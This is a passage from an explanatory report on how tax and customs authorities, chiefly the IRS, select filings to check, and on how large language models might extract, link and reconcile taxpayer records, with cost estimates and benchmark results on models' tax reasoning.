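# Using large language models to check every tax return and customs declaration: detection, errors, privacy and due process

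## How tax and customs authorities choose what to check

Most taxes and customs duties begin with a statement by the person who owes them. A taxpayer files a return listing income, deductions and the tax due. An importer files a customs declaration giving the goods' value, origin and tariff code, the number from the international Harmonized System that classifies a product and helps set its duty. Travellers declare what they are carrying. Tax and customs authorities accept most of these statements as they stand and look closely at only a small share.

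Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and can read documents, extract facts and write reasoned answers. A tax or customs authority could use one to read the invoices, contracts and bank records behind every filing, match them with other records and apply the law to the result. How much this would change depends on what authorities already do, which is more than many people think.

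The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, scores nearly every individual return it receives and runs it through matching programs. The IRS has limited capacity for examinations, the close reviews by officials that most people call audits.

Authorities check filings in three stages. In selection, the authority picks which filings to examine. Screening, a machine check of every filing, is part of this stage and produces only flags, which mark filings that may be wrong. In investigation, an official gathers evidence and asks the taxpayer for an explanation. In decision, the authority settles the amount due, and the taxpayer accepts or contests it. Faster selection does little for an authority that lacks the staff to investigate, and a flag that justifies sending a letter may be far too weak to justify a bill.

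### A tax return, from filing to closure

A hypothetical electrician works part of the week for a contractor, has a savings account, and does weekend jobs for private customers, some of whom pay cash. In April she files Form 1040, the individual income tax return, with a schedule for her business.

The IRS's computers check returns for arithmetic and clerical errors before any refund goes out. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) the agency sent 951,789 notices about nearly 1.2 million such errors on returns for tax year 2024. Other filters look for returns that an identity thief may have filed in someone else's name.

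The IRS then scores returns with the Discriminant Function (DIF), a formula that ranks them by how likely an examination is to change them. According to *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit*, an old article by Kauls, a program assigns numbers to various items on the return and combines them into one score, using a formula that the IRS keeps secret.

Discriminant analysis, as statisticians use it, starts from past returns for which officials have already worked out the correct tax. It divides them into those that needed a significant change and those that did not, and searches for the weights that push the two groups' scores as far apart as possible. In the simplest version the score is

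D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a feature of the return (vehicle costs as a share of receipts, say) and each w is the weight on that feature. If high vehicle costs went with errors in the past returns, the electrician's large van bill raises her score. The real formulas are probably more elaborate, and the van is only a guess at the kind of thing that counts. Either way, a high score reflects how returns like hers turned out. It contains no evidence that she overstated anything.

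The past returns with known answers come from the National Research Program, under which the IRS examines a random sample of returns, including many that look ordinary. If the IRS calibrated the score only on returns that the score had picked, it would never learn about errors in the returns it left alone. The IRS also uses the same random examinations for its official estimates of how much tax goes unpaid.

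Random audits are slow and expensive, so a score can become outdated between rounds. According to an IRS paper on a variant of DIF aimed at unreported income, the first formulas were based on returns for 1974 that officials had examined under an earlier random program. The IRS updated the formulas with returns for 1985, and in 1998 its researchers were asking for another update.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, thought the agency could also learn from its ordinary examinations. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019) records the disagreement. IRS managers replied that National Research Program data supported the DIF models and that the examination results in the report gave them nothing to act on. Ordinary examinations mostly cover returns that already looked suspicious, which is a reason for caution. But DIF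 has also missed revenue. In a separate audit, TIGTA looked at 1,142 returns with combined losses of $100,000 or more and found that examining them had brought an average assessment of $53,183. That was more than seven of the ten field examination strategies brought in the IRS's small-business division, which still relied on DIF for most of its selections.

Authorities also have aims besides yield. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), IRS policy also requires the agency to examine enough returns of every class to give all taxpayers "equitable consideration". If an authority pursued only the largest expected sums, whole groups of people would know that they would never be checked.

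Officials used to sort candidate returns by hand, but the IRS now uses a machine-learning model to do this for almost all Forms 1040. Money (2026) describes a diagram of AI-assisted selection from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the diagram, the tool gives each return a risk score, and a person reviews the result before the IRS decides whether to examine the return.

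Separately, and usually months after filing, the Automated Underreporter program compares the electrician's return with third-party reports, the records that employers, banks, brokers and others send to the IRS about the people they pay. The contractor has reported her wages on a Form W-2, and the bank has reported her interest on a Form 1099. If she forgot to report $900 of interest, the program finds the difference, and the IRS may send her a notice proposing an adjustment. She can agree or explain why the bank's figure is wrong.

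The IRS received 4.5 billion third-party reports in fiscal 2025 and closed 987,460 underreporter cases, which brought $5.9 billion in additional assessments. It closed them with the equivalent of 1,428 full-time staff, or roughly 690 cases each. The IRS does not count these cases as examinations in its tables. The program can't detect income that no third party reports, such as the cash homeowners pay the electrician for her weekend work, because the IRS has nothing to compare with her return.

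If the IRS does select her return for examination, it will most likely conduct the examination by mail. It conducted about 81% of the examinations it closed in fiscal 2025 by correspondence and the rest in the field, generally in person. She sends her receipts and mileage log, and an official compares them with her deductions, then proposes more tax, no change, or occasionally a refund. In fiscal 2025, 16,158 examinations ended with a refund, for a total of $10.4 billion, of which corporations received $7.8 billion.

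If the taxpayer accepts the result, the case closes. If she disputes it, she can appeal within the IRS and then go to court. The IRS normally has three years from the due date to assess more tax, six if she understated her income by 25% or more, and no limit for fraud.

### An import declaration, from filing to closure

Customs authorities use the same logic to choose what to check, but they must work around shipping schedules. At least 24 hours before a container of table lamps is loaded onto a ship from Vietnam to California, the carrier must send cargo details to US Customs and Border Protection, and the importer must send separate security data. The agency's Automated Targeting System checks this information against risk rules and past records. A rule might pick out a first-time importer, an odd route, a declared value far below the usual price for that tariff code, or a product that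 is subject to extra duties when it comes from a neighbouring country.

Most consignments go through on the data alone. For a few, an officer asks for the invoice and packing list, sends the container through a scanner, or has someone open it and count the lamps. Many other countries sort consignments into coloured lanes: green for release, yellow for a check of the documents, and red for a physical inspection. European Union law requires customs authorities to base their controls, other than random checks, primarily on computerised risk analysis.

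US customs can change the duty on goods after releasing them from the port. The importer files a fuller declaration within ten working days and deposits the duty it believes it owes. Officials can question the tariff code, value or origin, first by asking for information and then by giving notice that they intend to change the figure. They decide at "liquidation", the final calculation of duty, usually about ten months after entry. If the agency lets a year pass without liquidating or extending the deadline, the importer's own figure stands. An importer who disagrees with the result has 180 days to protest.

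Unlike income tax examiners, who can seldom check a business expense against a physical object, customs officers can compare a declaration with the goods. Customs authorities also use the same risk rules to look for drugs, weapons and unsafe products, so an inspection that finds no unpaid duty may still have been useful. Customs and Border Protection reviews a random sample of import declarations to estimate how much duty goes unpaid, much as the IRS does for tax with its National Research Program. For travellers, the whole process takes a few minutes, with an officer selecting someone, searching the bag and charging any duty on the spot.

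### How much officials examine

The IRS processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal 2025, including 162.8 million individual income tax returns. Tax year 2021 gives the fairest measure of audit coverage because it is the latest year for which the normal three-year limit on assessing more tax has expired. The IRS had examined, or was still examining, about 510,000 of the 161.2 million individual returns for that year, or 0.3%. The share was 6.6% for people who reported income of $10 million or more.

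More recent activity is harder to pin down, because the published counts disagree. Money reports, from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, that the agency opened 335,000 examinations in fiscal 2024 and 205,000 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 39%. The IRS's own Data Book cannot confirm this, since it counts examinations closed, and these barely moved: IRS figures show 505,514 in fiscal 2024, against 497,621 the year after. A third set of numbers comes from the inspector general by way of Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). It has the IRS starting about 387,000 examinations of individuals in 2024 and 307,000 in 2025. (The article calls this a 30% drop, but its counts work out at about 21%.)

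The two sets of figures for examinations opened presumably count different things, and it is not clear what. It is safe to say that the number fell, but not by how much. The cause is clearer. Taxgirl reports that the IRS's examination and collection staff shrank from 27,217 to 19,612 in the year to September 2025, and to 17,517 by the following January. The small-business division opened no examinations from March 2025 to the end of that fiscal year. The number of examinations closed held up because officials were finishing cases they had opened earlier.

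The tax gap is the difference between the tax owed for a year and the tax paid voluntarily and on time. The IRS projects it at $696 billion for tax year 2022, up from $688 billion for 2021. Of the 2022 figure, $539 billion comes from people and firms that filed a return but reported too little. Another $94 billion was reported but not paid, and $63 billion was owed by people who never filed. Better screening of returns applies mainly to the $539 billion, since the IRS already knows about tax that was reported but not paid.

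Examiners recommended $26.8 billion of additional tax in fiscal 2025, about a twentieth of the tax underreported each year. The comparison is loose because examinations closed in one year cover returns from several, and taxpayers disputed $12.6 billion of the recommended amount. The tax gap estimate is also probably low. TIGTA notes that the projections do not fully cover corporate income tax, income that passes through partnerships, foreign and illegal activity, or digital assets, because data are lacking.

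The IRS examines few returns, and it usually measures how well it chooses them by the no-change rate, the share of examinations that end with no change to the tax due. The rates below are the IRS's counts of no-change results divided by its counts of closed examinations.

| Type of return | No-change rate, tax year 2017 | No-change rate, tax year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All individual returns | 12% | 13% |
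| Individuals with income of $10 million or more | 24% | 43% |
| Corporations (except S corporations) | 35% | 37% |
| Partnerships | 39% | 89% |

The 2021 column overstates how often examinations find nothing to change, because those examinations tend to close sooner and more than 1,400 partnership cases for that year were still open. Even in the more reliable 2017 column, officials found nothing to change in well over a third of partnership examinations.

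These no-change rates can overstate or understate the share of examined returns that were correct. Large partnerships often own one another in many layers, and TIGTA attributes their high no-change rate partly to the difficulty of tracing a transaction to the partner who owes the tax. Some of the returns left unchanged may therefore contain errors that the examiner could not prove. In examinations by post, the rate can understate the share of correct returns, because a taxpayer who never answers the letter will often lose the deduction or credit even if the claim was valid.

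### What a language model adds

A fixed rule compares fields that a programmer chose in advance, such as the interest on the return and the interest on the bank's form. A statistical score weighs numbers taken from boxes. Neither can use a lease, an email or a pile of invoices until someone turns them into fields. An LLM can take the documents themselves, along with a question in ordinary language. It gets this ability from training to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, and from further training to follow instructions. Given the electrician's receipts, it might notice that two of the "van" repairs were to a family car, apply the rule on private use, and explain why the deduction looks too high. Given the maker's product sheet for the lamps, it might argue for a different tariff code. An official can check such an argument line by line, which is impossible with a DIF score alone,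 and the model can produce it without past returns containing the same mistake. But a wrong argument can read as smoothly as a right one, and the model's stated confidence may not match how often it is correct. An LLM also needs something to read, so if the homeowner paid cash and the electrician wrote no invoice, it is no more able to detect the payment than the matching program is.

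## Reading and matching the records of every taxpayer

Before a language model can check a return, the authority has to collect the relevant records, extract facts from them, link those facts to the right person and reconcile the amounts and dates. A person or a program then has to explain any remaining discrepancies. The IRS already does this with standardized records, such as the forms banks use to report interest. Bank statements, handwritten invoices and emails about loans are harder to process, and a mistake at one step usually carries into the next.

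Daniel Reyes, a hypothetical self-employed bicycle repairer, correctly declares sales of $62,000 for the year, but his bank account took in $91,400. The other $29,400 consists of a $20,000 business loan, $6,000 from his sister, a late payment of $2,600 for work he had declared the year before, and an $800 refund from a parts supplier. None of it belongs in this year's sales. A good system would leave him alone, or at most ask him a question or two.

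### Collecting the records

The authority tries to combine the return, third-party reports and its own past files into one folder for each taxpayer. For an employee with a savings account, that folder may be nearly complete. For Reyes it would be thin. The IRS would have a form from his card processor showing the year's card payments and another from his bank showing a few dollars of interest. US banks don't routinely report deposits, so the IRS would normally see his statements only if it asked him for them or summoned them from the bank, which it does mainly in examinations. Reading every trader's bank statements would therefore require a new reporting duty as well as a new model. Without that duty, screening would compare his return with the card form and miss the $91,400.

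An honest deduction can look unsupported if an expense invoice is missing from the taxpayer's folder, and a dishonest return can look clean if the records of a second bank account are missing.

Even the records the IRS does hold have long sat in separate systems. Its Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud store opened in April 2022, is supposed to bring them together. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) reports that the platform held 46 datasets in December 2025, including 37 of the 59 the IRS had planned and nine that were not in the plan. By then the IRS had revised the plan six times in three years and spent about $178.4 million. It expected to add the remaining 22 datasets by the end of September 2026. The platform holds more than 360 million individual and more than 160 million business taxpayer records, and the IRS wants to use it for new risk models as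 well as customer service.

A store like this could supply data to a language model, though TIGTA describes only a database, which had some problems controlling access. Several users kept their access after the IRS had withdrawn their permission, because nobody had set up the system to notify the platform's managers. The logs showed no unauthorised access to taxpayer records. 404 Media has obtained contract documents for an additional interface, built on software from the data-analysis company Palantir, which would let any application the IRS chooses use its data.

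Paper returns are another obstacle. The IRS set out in 2025 to scan most of them, but the National Taxpayer Advocate told Congress that the agency could not meet that goal in 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. Problems with vendors had forced the agency's staff to go back to processing most paper returns by hand.

### Extracting the facts

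Next, software turns a document into fields that a computer can compare. From one of Reyes's invoices, it should extract the date, customer, amount, work done and payment method, along with where each appears on the page. Older extraction software does this well when every document has the same layout. Someone has to specify where the total is on each new kind of invoice, which is unworkable for a country full of small traders. An LLM can usually find the total on an invoice it has never seen, and can work out that "new chain, 2 wheels trued, 140 pd cash" records a sale of $140.

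A language model's mistakes tend to be plausible. It may treat the balance still owed as the full price, count a deposit and the final invoice as two sales, or read a credit note as income. It may also skip a page of a long statement or make up a missing date.

Small error rates add up over a year of records. Suppose Reyes's bank statements have 400 lines and the model reads each correctly 99.5% of the time. It will make two mistakes on average, and if the errors are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of getting the whole year right. Bank statements, unlike a shoebox of handwritten receipts, contain a built-in check for such mistakes. The opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals has to equal the closing balance, and a few lines of ordinary code can test whether the extracted figures do.

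The IRS has been trying to extract data from paper for some time, with mixed results. The most detailed account, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found at least six projects for reading paper tax forms in the IRS's June 2025 inventory of AI uses. They came from different vendors and belonged to five business units. Two months later, the IRS had retired two of them. Tax forms have fixed boxes, so they are easier to read than the assorted records a trader keeps.

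An authority that relied on extraction would need to know the error rate for each kind of document and keep the results of its tests. In September 2026 the IRS's inspector general reported on five of the agency's AI uses. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five uses had no documentation of any testing (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The checks may have been good, but an outsider can't tell without records.

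### Linking records to a person

The authority next has to decide whether records in different files refer to the same person, firm or transaction, a step called record linkage. This is easy when both records carry the same correct Social Security number, as most forms sent to the IRS do. It is harder with bank transfers and invoices, which usually carry a name and perhaps an address.

The standard method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. For each field that the two records share, such as surname or date of birth, it uses two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(m/u). If it differs,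 the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The match weight is the sum:

W = Σ log₂(mᵢ/uᵢ), with (1 − mᵢ)/(1 − uᵢ) in place of mᵢ/uᵢ where field i differs

Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together. Suppose a payment app has an account for a Daniel Reyes with the same date of birth as the bicycle repairer but a different ZIP code. The comparison below uses invented but reasonable values.

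| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | Agrees | +7.49 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.89 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | Agrees | +14.26 |
| ZIP code | 0.85 | 0.0001 | Differs | −2.74 |
| Total | | | | +28.90 |

A weight of 28.90 means that this pattern is about 500 million times as likely if the two records belong to one person as if they belong to two. If the account could belong to any of 160 million taxpayers, the odds that it belonged to any particular one were about 1 to 160 million before the comparison. Multiplying those odds by 500 million gives roughly three to one in favour of a match, so there is about one chance in four that the app's customer is another Daniel Reyes. If the ZIP code had also agreed, the odds of a match would have been better than 100,000 to one.

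Authorities generally set two thresholds, linking pairs that score above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one and sending the rest to a clerk. The simple sum assumes that the fields are independent, which they often aren't. A father and son may share a full name and an address, and twins share a surname and a birthday, so the formula overstates the evidence that relatives' records belong to the same person. u should also be higher for a common surname than for a rare one.

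An LLM can help with pairs of records that the formula handles badly. A program that compares text will treat "Reyes Cycle Repair" and "D. Reyes, mobile bike mechanic" as a mismatch unless somebody has written a rule for such cases. An LLM can take both records as text and judge whether they describe the same business. Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer tested this in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), using standard collections of product listings and academic references. The best LLMs, given few or no worked examples, did about as well as smaller models trained on thousands of labelled pairs. No single prompt worked best in every case, so an authority would have to tune and test its own.

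Those results are encouraging, and newer models are presumably better, but test results don't carry over directly to a tax register. A fair share of the pairs in the test collections match, whereas almost every possible pair in a register is wrong. An LLM also couldn't compare everyone with everyone, since two files of 160 million records make about 26 quadrillion pairs. Linkage software avoids this problem by comparing only records that already share something, such as a date of birth, so it never considers the right record if someone has mistyped the date. A sensible design would use the formula, which takes little compute, for most pairs and give the LLM only the doubtful ones.

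Even very accurate linkage produces many errors at this scale. If an authority linked one outside source to 160 million returns and got 99.9% of the links right, 160,000 would still be wrong. With ten such sources and independent errors, about 1% of filers, or 1.6 million people, would have at least one wrong link. The IRS receives 4.5 billion third-party reports a year, so an error rate of one in a thousand would match 4.5 million of them to the wrong taxpayer. Each mismatched report can affect two people, by adding income to one person's record and leaving it out of another's.

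A matching check at the IRS failed in 2025. In June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied 47,289. According to an IRS official's court declaration, reported by Thomson Reuters, the software checked that ICE had filled in the address field but not that the entry was an address, so a ZIP code with the words "Unknown Address" passed. The IRS later concluded that nearly 5% of the disclosures, or more than 2,000, rested on data that might be incomplete or insufficient, though it did not necessarily give out the wrong person's address in each case.

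TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) also found the matching criteria unreliable, and The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* adds that inconsistent formatting in ICE's data contributed. An LLM would very likely have flagged "Unknown Address" as an invalid address, as would a short list of forbidden phrases, but either tool would have helped only if someone had thought to run the check.

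### Reconciling amounts and dates

Once the records are in the right folder, software can compare their dated amounts with the return and list the differences. Ordinary code should do the adding, because it doesn't make mistakes in long sums. The language model is more useful for suggesting what each amount is.

In the crudest comparison, Reyes's deposits exceed his declared sales by $29,400, or 47%. If the IRS treated all of that as hidden sales and taxed it at a combined rate of, say, 30%, it would demand $8,820 that he doesn't owe, before any penalty.

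IRS examiners already compare bank deposits with declared income, and they are supposed to subtract loans, gifts and transfers between the taxpayer's own accounts before treating the rest as income. An LLM with access to each taxpayer's bank statements, invoices and last year's return could attempt the same comparison for everyone.

| Deposits | Amount | What the records show | Reasonable treatment |
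|---|---|---|---|
| Finance company | $20,000 | One payment in, then equal monthly payments back to the same company | Probably a loan; the agreement would confirm it |
| L. Reyes | $6,000 | Same surname, no note with the transfer | Unknown until he explains |
| Late customer | $2,600 | Matches an invoice from the previous December | Leave out if last year's return included it |
| Parts supplier | $800 | Reyes pays this firm most months | Probably a refund |
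| All other deposits | $62,000 | Customers and card payments | Agrees with declared sales |

The model can make a good guess at three of the four. The repayments are strong evidence of a loan, and a fixed rule comparing totals would miss them. A better model wouldn't help much with the sister's $6,000, because a gift, a loan and payment for repairing a dozen bicycles all look the same on a bank statement. The surname doesn't settle which it was, or even prove that L. Reyes is a relative. Only Reyes or his sister can say what the money was for.

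Reconciliation can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. Suppose his card processor reports $38,000 of sales. That money is already among his bank deposits, so a program that added the two sources would credit him with $129,400, more than twice his real sales. Many processors also deduct their fee before paying out, so the card deposits are slightly lower than the reported sales. Businesses that count a sale when they send the invoice will differ from their bank statements every December and January. A system that flagged all such differences would flag a large share of self-employed people.

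### Explaining the mismatch

In the last step, the model describes the remaining difference in a note to an official or a letter to the taxpayer. In Reyes's case, a good note would exclude the loan, the late invoice and the refund, cite the lines that support each exclusion, and identify a single $6,000 transfer as the only item to ask him about. A bad note would report "unreported sales of $29,400", which nobody has established. The model might also err in his favour by calling the $6,000 a family gift, because such transfers often are.

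If every statement in the note has to cite a line in a record, a simple program can confirm that the line exists and contains the stated amount. This would catch an invented payment, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one. Checking whether a model applies the law correctly to the facts is harder still.

The IRS already uses AI for some writing of this kind, and staff read the result. According to the National Taxpayers Union, a US group that campaigns for lower taxes, one project rewrites tax notices in plainer language, and an official reviews the text before it goes out. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* that revenue agents can use generative AI (models that produce text) to write first drafts of document requests and audit reports.

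### What the computing would cost

A token is a word or part of a word. If an LLM read 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 English words) for each of 160 million returns, it would read 3.2 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $3.2 million.

That was a realistic price for a small model at the end of 2025, when Anthropic charged $1 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $5 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Output tokens, including the model's reasoning, cost five times as much. The estimate should include some output and allow for people like Reyes, whose statements and invoices would run well past 20,000 tokens. The second and third rows below assume that one return in five needs 200,000 tokens.

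| Work for 160 million returns | At $1 in, $5 out per million | At $5 in, $25 out per million |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens read and 1,000 written for each | $4.0 million | $20.0 million |
| The same, but 200,000 read for one return in five | $9.8 million | $48.8 million |
| As in the second row, with 10,000 written for each | $17.0 million | $84.8 million |

For comparison, the IRS told GAO that the two units most involved with AI had spent over $58 million on it in fiscal 2024. One of them, the research unit, reported spending over $28 million on AI in fiscal 2025 and planned to spend $32 million in 2026. These figures exclude maintenance and some staff costs, and the staff costs alone could add more than 30%. The cheapest version would cost about 7% of what the two units spent in 2024. The most expensive would cost nearly 50% more than they spent, but less than half as much as the data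 platform.

The table leaves out secure hosting, scanning, testing, repeat runs and staff, who would probably cost the most. If the model flagged 1% of returns, staff would have 1.6 million flags to check. At the pace of the IRS's underreporter program, about 690 cases per employee each year, that would take about 2,300 full-time staff, and cases like Reyes's are much messier than a missing interest form.

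### What tax authorities already use

The IRS system people mention most often in this connection is the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), which runs on Palantir's software. It is older than recent coverage suggests. The IRS (2020) approved a first privacy assessment in May 2020 that listed SNAP as a new system, still in development. In a second assessment, the IRS (2023) described a fairly modest research tool. Criminal investigators and staff in the wage earners' division used it to search by hand for fraud that the automatic filters had missed, and to find other returns connected with a suspicious one. Its only data source was the IRS's main program for screening refunds. The IRS stated that SNAP used no machine learning and answered "No" when asked whether computer matching occurred.

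More recent accounts sound very different. Fawbush's *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir’s AI and Data Tools*, citing WIRED's reporting, describes SNAP as an AI tool for finding the most valuable cases to audit. The pilot was meant to combine information from more than 100 business systems. Klippenstein's openly hostile newsletter, *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough*, quotes documents about "near real-time data analysis" by investigators and auditors.

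Both descriptions could be true if the IRS has extended the system since 2023, though the sums involved are a reason for caution about how far it has done so. According to Fawbush, the IRS awarded up to $11.8 million in January 2025 for SNAP and other Palantir tools together, and later set aside just under a tenth of that to improve SNAP. The contract limits SNAP to data the IRS already has, and Fawbush does not describe a language model reading taxpayers' documents. The Intercept (2026) reported that Palantir also supplies a separate platform, which the agency's criminal investigators have used since 2018.

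India has gone further in matching, largely by making the records tidy from the start. Under its goods and services tax (GST), a business pays tax on its sales and claims a credit for the tax that its suppliers charged it. One sale can leave several electronic records: an e-invoice, an "e-way bill" for moving the goods, an entry in the seller's return and a credit claimed by the buyer. Mondal (2026) reports in *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* that officials compare these records with one another, and increasingly with income tax returns, registrations and the taxpayer's history.

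More than 16.5 million businesses were paying GST in May 2026. A national system called BIFA (Business Intelligence and Fraud Analytics) searches their data for exceptions, and another platform looks for fake registrations and suspicious chains of credits. States such as Maharashtra also run their own data warehouses. One warning sign is a credit from a supplier whose registration the authorities later cancelled. The supplier may have been a sham, but the customer may also have bought real goods from a firm that then got into trouble.

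Mondal calls all of this "AI", but comparing fields in structured records takes rules and statistics. He writes that "more sophisticated AI tools" could help in future. E-invoices also remove much of the need for an LLM, because they are data from the start and nothing has to be extracted from them.

At the IRS, too, most uses of AI do not involve an LLM reading taxpayers' records. GAO counted 126 AI uses in June 2025, of which 77 were still in development. In compliance work, the typical tool looks for anomalies or calculates a risk score. The generative tools that the IRS has deployed include one for its IT help desk, FedScoop reports, while an AI tool for routing taxpayers' scanned mail was not yet in use. Staffing affects the use of older kinds of AI as well. An official in the IRS research unit told GAO that the agency might no longer deploy a model for ranking returns because it might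 not have anyone to carry out the audits.

The clearest case of AI reading what taxpayers send in is from November 2026. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS is piloting a tool for suspected fraud and identity theft. Machine-learning models still find the anomalies, and the agency compares the returns with other data. After the taxpayer has replied to the IRS, the new tool would go through the pages, summarise them, build a case and hand it to an employee to decide. Bracken doesn't name the model, but summarising free text is a task for an LLM. Jim Clifford, the official in charge of return integrity, gave no date for deployment but said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas once it had proved successful.

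## Whether a model can tell a wrong return from a right one

Daniel Reyes, the bicycle repairer, banked $2,600 this year for work that he had declared the year before. Whether he made a mistake depends on his accounting method. Under the accrual method, a business counts a sale when it earns the money, so Reyes declared it correctly. Under the cash method, a business counts a sale when the money arrives, so he should have put the $2,600 on this year's return. The bank statement is the same in both cases, so someone has to apply the law to determine whether a mismatch between it and the return is an error.

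Applying the law can involve several tasks, and models are better at some than others. Someone has to apply the rules to the facts, for example to decide whether a nephew counts as a dependent, and then compute the tax. Some returns also rest on an aggressive arrangement, in which every step may look lawful and the dispute is over whether the steps together produce the tax saving the taxpayer claims.

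### Computing the tax

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 51 invented federal returns. The researchers work at Column Tax, which makes tax software. They supplied every wage form, birth date and bank figure correctly, so the models only had to fill in Form 1040. A return counted as correct if every line they checked matched the known answer, and an error on one line usually causes errors in the lines that depend on it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns.

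Some of the errors were tiny. For a head of household with taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the 10% and 12% rates and got $2,789. The right answer is $2,792, because people with taxable income under $100,000 have to use a printed table, in which everyone from $26,000 up to $26,050 owes the tax on $26,025. Allowing errors of up to $5 a line raised Gemini's score to 52%. Other errors were more serious, such as getting the eligibility rules for the Child Tax Credit wrong.

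In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on returns for tax year 2025. GPT-6 got 38% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40%. With web search, they got 66% and 64%. The scores without search are surprisingly close to those from 2025. However, the tax year was different, and the models had to do the calculations without writing programs, which they would normally use.

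If an authority used such a model to recompute every return and flagged any difference, it would flag about a third of the correct ones, assuming the model did no better on real returns than on these. It has no reason to use a model for this, because ordinary tax software computes the tax exactly when given the right facts.

### Applying a rule to facts

Researchers most often test this with SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguities, and 376 short cases. In 276 of the cases, the model has to say whether a claim, such as "Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000", follows from the law. In the other 100, it has to calculate the tax due.

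Recent models do well. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models. Gemini 3 Pro got 95% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-5.1 got 82% of the tax amounts exactly right. GPT-4o, an older model, got 10% of the amounts right.

These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because SARA has been public since 2020 and the models may have seen it in training. To check, the researchers asked each model to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from several reworded versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, and GPT-4.1 scored between 31% and 37%. When the researchers then changed the figures in the cases and in the law, GPT-5's score on yes-or-no questions that involve calculation fell from 98% to 73%. Random guessing would score about 50% on these questions.

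Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The false claims in many of the new questions were off by only 1% to 5%, so a model had to calculate precisely to spot them. When GPT-5 had to state the tax itself, its score fell only from 80% to 74%.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the calculation is. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) selected 35 hard SARA calculations, and the best model tested got 44% right, give or take about 16 points. None of those models is recent. *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice with about 7,300 examples, and every model tested on it also struggled with calculation and reasoning.

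SARA also leaves out much of what makes tax law hard, because its makers deliberately removed the ambiguity. US law lets a business deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses. If Reyes flies to a bicycle trade fair and stays on for a week at the beach, deciding how much he may deduct takes judgment, which a model can't replace with more careful calculation. Choosing a tariff code for imported goods often takes the same kind of judgment.

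An authority's records will often contradict one another, and those contradictions may be what it is looking for. In one SARA case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband, so she owed $6,621. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) added a sentence stating that the couple had filed jointly. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621 and gave no warning. Across 108 such contradictions, the four models most accurate on the normal cases gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time.

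The researchers then asked the same models whether the facts were complete and consistent, without asking for the tax. This time the four models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the normal cases. That is encouraging for screening, which is mostly checking. The models caught nearly all the conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of those over dependents, partly because a child doesn't always legally count as a dependent.

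However, the check was useless for finding incomplete files, because across all six models in the study it reported missing facts in 80% of the normal cases. Each contradiction was also stated bluntly in a very short story, whereas in a real file, line 212 of a bank statement might contradict a footnote in a lease.

### Judging an aggressive arrangement

Advisers to wealthy taxpayers look for combinations of rules that produce a deduction or a delay in paying tax that Congress never intended, and they seldom get the arithmetic wrong. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used a dataset they call Shelter Check to test whether models could follow such schemes.

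It contains 36 known US strategies. Of these, 29 come from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, and the rest come from court cases, an IRS news release and two well-known flaws in the 2017 tax act. Public accounts leave out the details needed to copy a scheme, so reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours. The file for each scheme contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position, the goals, the steps and a legal analysis of why the scheme arguably works. The analyses have 193 numbered steps in total.

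In the first strategy, a foreigner owns an asset with a tax cost of $100 and a value of $20, and an American taxpayer wants to claim the $80 loss. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust. In a later step, the American gets the sole power to take the property or income of a smaller trust. In an altered version, the foreigner gets that power instead, so the American can't claim the loss. The researchers wrote one such version, which no expert would accept, for each of the 36 strategies.

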